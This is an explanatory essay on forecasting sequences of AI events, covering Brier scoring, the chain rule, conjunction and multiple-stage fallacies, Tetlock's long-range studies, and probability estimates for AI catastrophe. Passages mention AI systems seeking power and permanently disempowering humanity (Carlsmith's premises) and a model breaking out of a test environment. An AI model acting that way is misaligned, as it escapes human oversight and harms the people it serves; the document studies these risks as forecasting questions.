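# Forecasting long sequences of AI releases, regulations and incidents

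## What is being forecast, and how is it scored?

Developments in AI tend to come in chains. A company releases a model, someone misuses it or it malfunctions, a government responds, and the response changes what the company releases next. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo tried to describe such a chain in advance in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the next five years. In April 2025 he and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a longer and more detailed account that runs to the end of 2027. Other forecasters don't write a narrative and instead ask a panel dated questions, which it answers with probabilities.

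A *sequence* is a set of events in a stated order, such as a release, an incident, a law and a delayed release. A *path* is one complete way that sequence could unfold, with the order and timing of every event. One sequence has many paths, since the law might follow the incident by two months or by three years. A *scenario* is a description of one path, written to be coherent and plausible, and it need not include a probability.

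### Releases, regulations and incidents

Even releases, which look like the simplest of the three kinds of event, can be hard to date. A company may announce a model on one date, open it to a few customers on another and sell it to the public on a third. It is also less clear than it used to be what counts as a new model. The scenario AI 2027 predicted that "finishes training" would become a misnomer, because companies would keep retraining the same systems. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review by the group behind the scenario, judged this correct because OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are probably different continuations of one base model.

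A regulation has several stages: proposal, vote, entry into force, the date its duties begin to apply, and the first time an authority enforces them. The first and last stages can be years apart. Someone who forecasts only that "the government regulates AI" could claim success at any stage.

Incident forecasts can use a standard definition from the OECD. *Name it to tame it* defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. If the harm is only potential, the event is an "AI hazard". A model breaking out of a test environment without causing harm would be a hazard, though newspapers may well report it as an incident.

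### Five questions about one chain

Suppose that in January 2027 a forecaster writes down the following (invented) chain.

1. March 2027: a company releases a model that can find and exploit software flaws unaided.
2. July 2027: criminals use the model to shut down a hospital network.
3. January 2028: the national legislature passes a law requiring outside tests before release.
4. July 2028: the company delays its next model because the tests are unfinished.

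The simplest question is *whether* an event will happen. It needs a closing date, such as the end of 2028, because without one a forecast that the event will happen can never be proved false.

Whether an event happens and when it happens are separate questions, and forecasters often get one right and the other wrong. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario put American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and the first AI victory over humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both came in late 2022, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Events can also come later than forecast. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, forecast in 2018 that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked the forecast a miss in 2019, but by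 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

The order of events matters because it limits which events can explain others. If a legislature passes a law before a hospital attack, the attack cannot have caused the law.

Predicting what would follow an event requires a conditional forecast, the probability of one event given another. A forecaster may think a testing law is unlikely overall but very likely if an attack shuts down a hospital network. A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition occurs, so if there is no attack, nobody can score the forecast of what legislators would have done after one.

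*Whether the whole path comes true* is the most demanding question, and the answer can never be more probable than the least likely step.

### Horizon, length and rounds

The *horizon* of a forecast is the time between making it and the event or date it concerns. For the four events above, the horizons are two, six, twelve and eighteen months. The sequence's length is the number of events in it, which is four here. A *round of interaction* is one step in which an actor responds to what another actor has just done. The invented chain has three rounds: criminals respond to the release, legislators to the attack, and the company to the law.

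A forecast can be high on one of these measures and low on another. A 1980 forecast had world population growing from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. Its horizon is twenty years, its length is one, and very little in the outcome depends on one actor responding to another. By contrast, an AI company might release a model on Monday, hackers publish a way round its safeguards on Wednesday, the company withdraw the model on Friday, and a regulator demand documents the week after. That sequence has four events and three rounds within two weeks. A sequence can also be long with no rounds, as when four companies each release an annual model on a schedule fixed long before.

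If forecasts eighteen months out do badly, the cause may be the length of time or the number of reactions that occur within it. We can't separate these two effects if we record only dates.

### Scoring a single forecast

Forecasters commonly start from a *base rate*, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable cases. The rate depends on which cases are counted as comparable. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, examines judgments that political forecasters made in 1988 and 1997 about which states would declare themselves nuclear powers. Of the 21 candidates on the 1988 list, three (India, Pakistan and North Korea) did so within 25 years, a rate of 14 per cent. If the list had included all 200 or so states, the same three cases would have given a rate of about 1.5 per cent.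 The testing law poses the same problem, because the base rate for all AI bills differs from the rate for bills introduced just after a disaster, and the second group may hold only a handful of cases.

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*. For one forecast it is

(f − x)²

where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives the model release a probability of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Averaging over many forecasts gives the forecaster's score, and lower is better. Anyone can get 0.25 by answering 0.5 every time.

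The Brier score is a "proper" rule, meaning that forecasters expect to do best by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Stating 1 gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse.

A good score depends on two skills, calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so about 70 per cent of the events to which a forecaster gives 0.7 should occur. *Discrimination* is skill in giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. A forecaster can be well calibrated without discriminating. One who in 1988 had given each of the 21 nuclear candidates a probability of 14 per cent would have been perfectly calibrated over the 25 years, but would not have distinguished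 North Korea from Sweden.

Tetlock and colleagues separate the two by splitting the average score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

In the Brier score, uncertainty equals b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, and resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. On the nuclear questions, the specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and the non-specialists 0.057 (lower is better). Their calibration errors were almost the same, at 0.002 and 0.003. Nearly all of the specialists' advantage came from their higher resolution, which was 0.046 compared with 0.023 for the non-specialists.

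The uncertainty term also explains why a Brier score means little by itself. Forecasters can score well on rare events without any insight. Answering "no" to all 21 candidates, for example, would have scored 0.14 at 25 years, comfortably better than 0.25. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that looked into the record of forecasts ten or more years ahead, points out that people who forecast sport or weather may score better than people who forecast new social movements simply because their subject is easier. A fair comparison needs the same questions, or at least a simple baseline such as "no change" or the base rate.

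The Brier score is also a poor fit for rare disasters, because it changes little between one very small probability and another. If a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gave it a probability of 0.1 scores 0.81 and one who gave it 0.01 scores 0.98, although their forecasts differ tenfold. The logarithmic score, −ln(f) for an event that happens, gives 2.3 and 4.6. Tetlock and colleagues report both scores. Their forecasters had to answer in steps of 0.1, and 65 per cent of the answers were zero.

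### Why a story is hard to grade

All of this assumes a clear question and a numerical forecast, and scenarios often provide neither. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, says in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working things out in detail produces specific hypotheses. He thinks these are valuable even when a particular one is unlikely.

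Vagueness can make a forecast impossible to score. One 1972 forecast in Open Philanthropy's collection put the concentration of carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check. Another, from 1964, was for a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could have come true in quite different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Tetlock and colleagues use a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who sees the future perfectly could answer it without asking what it means. They concede that their own phrase about formally declared nuclear powers gave trouble. The word "because" would probably make the fourth event in the invented chain fail the test, since the company can delay its model for several reasons at once and announce whichever it likes.

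Missing probabilities are almost as big a problem for scoring. If half of someone's predictions come true, they did well if they gave each one a 50 per cent chance, but poorly if they gave each one 90 per cent. Scenarios usually don't state a confidence level, so readers have to guess it.

Somebody also has to decide which sentences count as predictions. The grader for *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) went through Kokotajlo's scenario by hand and found 33 predictions, counting even "the hype is building". An AI model given the same task found 29. The grader accepted 23 of these, including two that the hand count had missed, but the model had also merged separate claims and skipped some passages. The number of predictions in AI 2027 also depends on who is counting. AI Futures Project computed its pace figures from 15 numerical predictions and discussed the rest of the text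 in prose, while an independent tracker, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), follows 53. It rates 27 of them (51 per cent) as confirmed, ahead or on track. That share rises to 61 per cent if the nine predictions that nobody can test yet are excluded.

Giving partial credit also changes the score. Of 69 forecasts that the State of AI Report has graded, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48 per cent if only hits count and 57 per cent if partials get half credit. A forecast is graded "partial" if its direction was right but a condition failed, such as the size or the company. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* describes a forecast that opposition to data centres would become a campaign issue and would affect the results of the 2026 elections. The first claim came true, and the forecast was graded "partial".

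Generous and strict graders can give the same predictions very different scores. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86 per cent accuracy over 147 predictions, counting 12 "essentially correct" ones that were off by a year or two. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu checked the list cited for that figure and got 7 per cent. Partial credit for near misses cannot explain a gap that large, so the two graders must have interpreted the predictions' wording very differently.

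Forecasts made in good faith with stated odds can still be hard to score. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster scores ten predictions about AI capabilities that she made in January, each with a probability of roughly 80 or 20 per cent. One was that AI could write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. By August, AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the systems could write up the results unaided. She calls the prediction ambiguous, and "beaten in spirit".

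Some claims in a scenario are already true when it is published. AI 2027 describes companies training a model on internet text and then teaching it to follow a written specification, which AI Futures Project says was already happening at publication and was therefore easy to predict. Early events in a scenario are especially likely to be easy in this way, so a grade that combines them with later events will look too good. One remedy, used in the evaluation of *What 2026 Looks Like*, is to mark each claim from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on) for difficulty. Multiplying the marks gives more credit for correct predictions that were hard to make, but the difficulty mark is a matter of judgment, and the grader spent about an hour on the whole exercise. There is also no agreed total that counts as good. *The track record of futurists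 seems fine* reaches the verdict in its title but acknowledges that no clear quantitative benchmark separates "fine" from "bad".

### Three ways to grade a path

Suppose the forecaster of the invented chain had also given each event a probability of happening by the end of 2028, and that events then went as follows. The pace column shows the forecast number of months divided by the actual number.

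| Event | Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model release | March 2027 | 0.9 | April 2027 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Hospital attack | July 2027 | 0.6 | February 2028 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Testing law | January 2028 | 0.3 | December 2027 | 0.49 | 1.09 |
| Delayed release | July 2028 | 0.5 | did not happen | 0.25 | none |

A grader who scores the forecast *event by event* and counts hits will report 75 per cent, because three of the four events came true. The average Brier score is 0.23, barely better than answering 0.5 throughout, mainly because the forecaster had thought the law unlikely. Neither figure depends on the order of the events, so both would stay the same if the dates were shuffled within the deadline.

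Scoring *by order* means checking which event came first in each pair. Of the three pairs among the events that happened, two are in the forecast order. The third is the attack and the law. The law passed before the attack, so it can't have been the response that the forecast described. AI 2027 may have failed in a similar way. According to the tracker, most of its capability predictions were running late when Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws. The scenario had placed this in early 2027, about a year after the report. The tracker's summary is that risks arrived before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them.

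Grading *by pace* compares how fast events moved with how fast they moved in the scenario. The AI Futures Project describes four steps: write a detailed trajectory, wait, check whether reality is roughly on track and, if so, estimate its relative speed, then stretch or shrink the rest of the forecast to match. This relative speed is the *pace multiplier*. At 0.65, progress runs at 65 per cent of the predicted speed, so twelve months of predicted progress takes about eighteen and a half months.

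This works well for quantities that grow, such as revenue or benchmark scores, but the grader still has several choices to make. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions in AI 2027 concerned computing power. AI Futures Project puts the pace of progress at 58 to 66 per cent of the scenario's when it averages by category, so that computing power counts once, and at 75 per cent (mean) or 84 per cent (median) when it averages over single predictions. It prefers the first method because it considers computing power less informative about progress than the other categories. It can also be unclear which forecast to score against. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on its published graph, which contained an error.

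The method suits laws and incidents less well. The table's average pace of 0.74 describes neither the slow attack nor the early law, and the delayed release has no pace.

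## Why is a whole sequence less likely than its steps?

The forecaster of the invented chain gave the model release a probability of 0.9, the hospital attack 0.6, the testing law 0.3 and the delayed release 0.5. Multiplying the four figures gives 0.08, which would be the chance that all four events happen if they were independent. But the forecaster put them in one chain because each makes the next more likely.

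The correct calculation uses the *chain rule*:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A and B and C)

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor is an ordinary probability, and each later one is a conditional forecast, which assumes that all the earlier events have happened.

In the invented chain, the criminals use the released model, so an attack cannot happen without a release. An overall attack probability of 0.6 therefore means a probability of 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 given a release. Suppose legislators would pass the law with probability 0.45 after an attack and 0.075 without one, which keeps the law's overall probability at 0.3. Suppose also that the company would delay its next model with probability 0.8 after an attack and a law. The chain rule then gives 0.9 × 0.67 × 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.22 for the whole sequence, more than two and a half times the first answer.

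That is still lower than 0.3, the probability of the least likely step. No factor can be greater than 1, so adding an event can't raise the product. The 0.22 is the probability that all four events happen by the end of 2028. The exact path, with a law in January 2028 and a delay that July, is much less likely.

### Steps that share a cause

If six independent steps each have a probability of 0.8, the chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. The odds are therefore almost three to one against the whole scenario, even though each step is very likely.

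AI events often have a *common cause*, such as the overall speed of AI progress. Suppose that progress is fast in half of the possible worlds, where each step has a probability of 0.95, and slow in the other half, where each step has a probability of 0.65. Each step still has an average probability of 0.8, but the whole six-step path now has a probability of (0.95⁶ + 0.65⁶) / 2 = 0.41.

| Step | Probability given all earlier steps | Path so far, common cause | Path so far, independent steps |
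|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

The second column rises because each step that happens is evidence of a fast world. After five steps, the probability of a fast world has risen from 0.5 to 0.87. A forecaster who keeps writing 0.8 in that column ignores this evidence.

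The common cause also makes failures cluster. It raises the chance that three or fewer of the six steps happen from 10 per cent, if the steps are independent, to 18 per cent. The scenario is therefore more likely both to come true in full and to be badly wrong.

If we know only that each of the six steps has a probability of 0.8, the whole path could have any probability from 0 to 0.8. The probability is 0.8 if the events always happen or fail together, and 0 if the six never all happen, which is possible when one event tends to prevent another. For example, a strict testing law might prevent the incident that a scenario lists next.

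### Many orders, one endpoint

So far the order of events has not mattered. Six events can happen in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 orders. If all six were certain to happen and every order were equally likely, a forecaster who named one order would have a 0.14 per cent chance of being right.

In practice, most of the orders are impossible because some events cause others. Say the six events are a release, an incident and a withdrawal at each of two companies. Each company's three events can come in only one order, which leaves 20 ways to interleave them. If these are equally likely, each has a 5 per cent chance. That is much higher than one in 720, but still low given that all six events are certain to happen.

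An endpoint can be much more likely than any single path to it. A legislature might require outside tests after a hospital attack, after a laboratory leak, after an election, or because another country did so first. Twenty separate paths, each with a 2 per cent chance, would give the law a 40 per cent chance. A forecaster could sensibly tell a hospital or company to prepare for the law while having little idea how it will come about.

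A scenario writer still has to choose one path, and choosing the most likely event at each point does not produce a typical one. Lifland gave AXRP the example of a very strange event with a 3 per cent chance of happening in any given month. In each month, the most likely outcome is that nothing strange happens. Yet over 24 months, if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52 per cent. He thinks AI 2027 probably contained too few surprises, though he notes that critics can criticize any particular surprise as far-fetched. For example, the scenario's AIs end up with one specific set of goals, and he recalls that the team gave that outcome a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

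### Adding up the delays

Errors in timing accumulate along a sequence too. Suppose a sequence has nine delays, one before each event, and that each has a standard deviation (a measure of typical error) of 3 months. If the delays are independent, long ones partly cancel short ones, and the standard deviation of the total is 3 × √9 = 9 months. If they are fully shared, so that all run long or short together, nothing cancels and the total is 3 × 9 = 27 months. In between, with a correlation of ρ between each pair of n delays and a standard deviation of σ for each, the formula is

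σ × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

A correlation of 0.5 gives about 20 months, which is much closer to 27 than to 9.

If each delay is expected to last four months, the ninth event is expected after three years. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that it arrives within three months of that date is 26 per cent if the delays are independent and 9 per cent if they are fully shared. The common cause that made the six-step path more likely therefore makes its dates harder to forecast.

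Shared delays are at least easier to correct. If the first event is two months late and the delays are fully shared, the ninth will be 18 months late, and the forecaster can move every date at once. This is the reasoning behind stretching the rest of AI 2027 by a pace multiplier. If the delays are independent, a late first event doesn't help predict how long the later delays will be.

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, applies the same kind of sum to businesses that use AI in one stage of their work. One example has three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. The total delay or cost can be the sum over the stages, and an outside factor may affect several of them at once. A computer draws a value for each stage, with a chosen amount of dependence between them, adds the values and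 repeats this many times. Because there is little data on AI failures, Perrier proposes borrowing distributions from similar processes, such as conventional warehouse robots. For laws and incidents, which are rarer and less alike than warehouse orders, the correlation would be mostly a matter of judgment, and as the earlier example shows, correlation can triple the error.

### Why a detailed story seems likely

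People don't usually do this arithmetic when they read a scenario. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people's judgments obey the conjunction rule, that two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. Breaking this rule is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

Their best-known test of forecasters was in July 1982 at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. A second group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations in 1983. Everyone answered on a nine-point scale from less than 0.01 per cent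 to 50 per cent or more.

The professionals' probability estimates had a geometric mean of 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high, for the invasion and the suspension together. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because any year with both events is also a year with a suspension.

The result is weaker because no forecaster saw both versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Mentioning Poland may have reminded the second group of a route to a suspension that the first group had overlooked. If so, the first group's figure was too low, more because they failed to think of that route than because they made an error in logic.

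Other questions in the same study fit this reading. The forecasters' mean estimate was 0.22 per cent for a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36 per cent for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the gap was smaller here because a large fall in consumption makes people think of higher prices anyway. In a similar test, students gave a probability of 2.2 per cent to a flood in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, and 3.1 per cent to an earthquake in California that causes such a flood.

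However, forgetting a route can't explain the experiments in which each person saw both statements. In one, 115 students read about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58 per cent judged "has had one or more heart attacks and he is over 55" more probable than "has had one or more heart attacks". The share fell to 29 per cent when the second fact concerned a different, unrelated man, so a plausible link between the two facts doubled the error rate.

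Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it more natural to judge how likely a diplomatic break (B) would be after an invasion (A) than to judge how likely both are. The first probability is high, and it raises their estimate of the second. In terms of the chain rule, people use P(B | A) in place of P(A) × P(B | A), and partly forget that the invasion has to happen first.

Readers of a scenario have many chances to make this mistake, because each event is written to follow naturally from the one before. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main way to set probabilities. They add that scenarios tend to bias people towards an outcome reached by a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure.

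Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, applied the Polish result to futurists in *Conjunction Fallacy*, asking readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. He later named an error in the opposite direction.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The *multiple-stage fallacy* is to split an event into many steps, give each a cautious probability, multiply them and conclude that the event is very unlikely. Six steps at 90 per cent each give 53 per cent, but six at 50 per cent give less than 2 per cent. People who are unsure about a step tend to choose a probability near 50 per cent, so the result can depend on the number of steps rather than on any knowledge of the subject. A sceptic can lower the result further by listing more steps.

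Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis and replies to it. Besides the pull towards middling numbers, Yudkowsky names two faults. People multiply overall probabilities where they need conditional ones, and they treat a step as necessary when there are other ways to reach the next stage. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages by his initial beliefs instead of asking what he would believe about Trump after watching him win the earlier ones. Writing 0.8 all the way down the table above is the same mistake. Yudkowsky thinks even people who know the rule struggle to avoid it, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through it.

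His other example was Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work for him. Kaufman answers that each probability in the estimate was conditional on the earlier steps going well, and that he knows of no other route likely enough to matter. He was also not looking for a reason to say no, since he had set in advance a threshold above which he would sign up. He concedes that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps vividly enough, and that this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously. His first version also had so many categories of "other" failure that together they came to 75 per cent.

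Kaufman supports the method by pointing out that people commonly use it to estimate a conversion funnel, the share of people who get through each step towards, say, a purchase. He says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But it is only weak evidence that the method works for a sequence of AI events, because a business can count how many people pass each step and correct its figures, which nobody can do for a sequence that will happen only once. Kaufman himself has seen only two alleged failures and asks for more examples of both success and failure.

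### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that, before 2070, AI systems will seek power over people and so cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. This estimate can be used to test both errors. Each probability below is conditional on the premises above it.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | All premises so far |
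|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
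| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent, and in May 2022 raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Having to put a number on every step guards against the conjunction fallacy, even for someone who finds the story convincing. The whole picture also strikes Carlsmith as a very specific way for things to go, and he expects such visions of the future to be generally wrong. Tversky and Kahneman's work gives reason for this kind of doubt.

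He was also aware of the multiple-stage fallacy, and his estimate avoids some of it. His probabilities are explicitly conditional: for instance, he says the chance of serious damage rises a lot if we assume strong incentives and that safe systems are much harder to build. He lists ways a catastrophe could happen even if a premise is false, such as someone building the systems out of scientific curiosity, and would add a percentage point or two for them. But four of his six figures lie between 40 and 65 per cent, where Yudkowsky would expect an unsure person's figures to fall.

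Small changes to such figures greatly change their product. Raising the first five by ten percentage points each gives 12 per cent, and lowering them by ten gives 1.8 per cent. Carlsmith found that his low and high guesses gave results from about 1 to 40 per cent, and that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood.

As a check, he restated the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because he had tried to make the two versions match and was used to thinking in six steps. He also warns that using fewer premises can hide necessary steps.

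Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses the three-premise version in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He gives the premises probabilities of about 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. He thinks even this is too low, partly because he may not have escaped the fallacy himself.

Nearly all of the gap between Carlsmith's 5 per cent and Soares's 77 per cent comes from two premises, which concern how hard it is to make such systems safe and whether people would contain the unsafe ones. Both men multiply the same three premises, so the number of steps can't account for the gap. The first premise, on how soon the technology will arrive, explains little of it, since using Soares's 85 per cent there would raise Carlsmith's answer only to 6 per cent. Soares says the difference is too large to be about method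 alone.

Soares does object to the method, because the result depends on whether catastrophe or survival is treated as the outcome that requires several things to happen. Carlsmith requires several things to go wrong for a catastrophe, but one could equally require several things to go right for survival. Soares gives the example of needing at least 20 years to prepare (50 per cent), a fairly easy technical problem (75 per cent) and a competent research culture (60 per cent), which makes the chance of survival 22.5 per cent. He doesn't endorse these numbers, but they show that moderate probabilities can make survival look unlikely as easily as catastrophe. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes the two approaches as an intersection, in which all the conditions must hold, and a union, in which any one of several is enough.

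Carlsmith, whose replies appear in Soares's text, objects that humanity might survive without all three conditions, so the survival argument must also allow for other routes. He thinks some claims really do require many separate things, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, and that the probabilities of those things should be multiplied. If one factor drives several steps, he would make it a separate premise, as the calculation with fast and slow worlds does. Examples might be a fast rise in AI capabilities or general incompetence in society's response. He adds that some of his premises have little physical connection, since the difficulty of the technical problem doesn't depend on when the technology arrives. They may still be linked through the forecaster. Soares points out that if the first steps of someone's prediction come true, that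 person probably understood something, so the later steps deserve more confidence.

The same argument came up again after Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog estimated the risk of extinction or permanent loss of control in five stages. He gave a 10 per cent chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent AI, 70 per cent that ordinary training makes it safe, 70 per cent that better methods work if ordinary training doesn't, 60 per cent that people shut it down after a near miss, and 20 per cent that it could not defeat humanity. Multiplying the chances that each of these is false gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 per cent. He defends the method by saying that he conditioned each stage on the ones before, and that people also err by failing to multiply.

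Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replies that a forecaster can say "given the earlier stages" without having imagined them properly. He objects in particular to giving each stage a generically cautious probability, and shows that this habit can also produce alarming answers. For example, someone who knows nothing about the year 2093 might give humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in that year. Using the same estimate for each of 100 years implies a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe.

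The blogger's second and third stages are linked. If ordinary training fails to make AI safe, the task is probably harder than he thought, so the better methods are also less likely to work. Lowering their chance of success from 70 to 40 per cent for this reason alone would double his estimate, to 5.2 per cent.

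## How fast does accuracy fall as forecasts reach further ahead?

To use the chain rule, a forecaster must estimate a probability for every step, including the distant ones. In the invented chain, the model release is two months away and the delayed release is eighteen months away. If accuracy falls steeply over that period, the later probabilities may be little better than guesses, even if the forecaster multiplies them carefully.

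The psychologist Philip Tetlock wrote that in his research on political experts, accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy, quotes this line but says the decline was smaller than he had assumed. Tetlock compared forecasts one or two years ahead with forecasts mostly three to five years ahead. When he published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and nobody could score the last of the 25-year forecasts until 2022.

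### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The forecasts that came due in 2022 were about nuclear powers and borders. The nuclear forecasts are the ones used earlier to explain the Brier score. Thirteen people answered the nuclear questions in 1988, and 34 answered both sets in 1997. For the nuclear questions, they gave the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The border questions were about whether a region would break away from a given state, or whether a border between two states would move. Nine of the 40 changes in the border questions had happened by 2022, including the break-up of Sudan and changes to the border between Russia and Ukraine.

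Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly. They used only subjects on which 5 to 25 per cent of the possible changes happened within 25 years. This was meant to avoid questions that are too hard, such as who will be the American president in 25 years, and questions that are too easy, such as whether North Korea is more likely than Iceland to build a nuclear bomb.

In 1997, people counted as specialists if they had written articles or other analyses on the subject, which gave 11 specialists on nuclear weapons and 9 on borders. In 1988, people counted if a good part of their career had involved nuclear weapons, and four qualified. The table gives Brier scores.

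| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons:** share that happened | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Stating the base rate every time | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **Borders:** share that happened | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Stating the base rate every time | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

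The base rates in the table are the actual frequencies, which nobody could have known in advance, so they are a demanding standard.

Forecasts got worse with the horizon on both subjects. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that the error grew by 0.002 for each additional year ahead on nuclear weapons and by 0.005 on borders. Specialists did clearly better than the other forecasters on nuclear weapons, with an average error of 0.034 against 0.057. On borders they averaged 0.097 against 0.092, a difference small enough to be chance.

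Some of this decline comes from harder questions rather than a loss of skill. More events happen in 25 years than in five, so the base rate moves closer to 50 per cent and the uncertainty term of the Brier score grows. On both subjects, someone who always forecast the base rate would have scored 0.08 worse on the 25-year questions than on the 5-year ones. The nuclear specialists scored only 0.03 worse, so their lead over the base rate grew from roughly zero to 0.05. The border forecasters scored 0.09 worse, and their lead shrank from 0.03 to 0.02.

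Forecasting 25 years ahead, nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the declarations that happened and 9 per cent to those that did not, while border specialists gave 37 and 14 per cent.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear weapons were easier to forecast because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while political science has fewer durable principles about when borders move. They think a few questions might reproduce much of the specialists' judgment: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is under threat, and whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, or sanctions or aid persuade it to stop. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998,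 and North Korea tested one in 2006.

The specialists also raised fewer false alarms, even though people whose careers depend on a danger have a reason to exaggerate it. When they gave a nuclear declaration more than a 50 per cent chance, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for non-specialists.

### A small sample from a quiet period

These results come from very few events. Five of the 42 nuclear questions (21 in each year) ended in a declaration, and these five involved only three countries because the researchers asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years. The 5-year results depend on a single event, Pakistan's tests in 1998. As few as three specialists answered some of the 1988 questions. Horizon and specialist knowledge together explain only about 5 per cent of the variation in nuclear scores.

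The forecasters also worked fast, at about a country a minute. They gave zero for 65 per cent of their answers because they had to answer in steps of 0.1, and zero was the nearest step to a small chance such as 3 per cent. This rounding has little effect on Brier scores but a large effect on logarithmic scores when an event given a zero chance happens.

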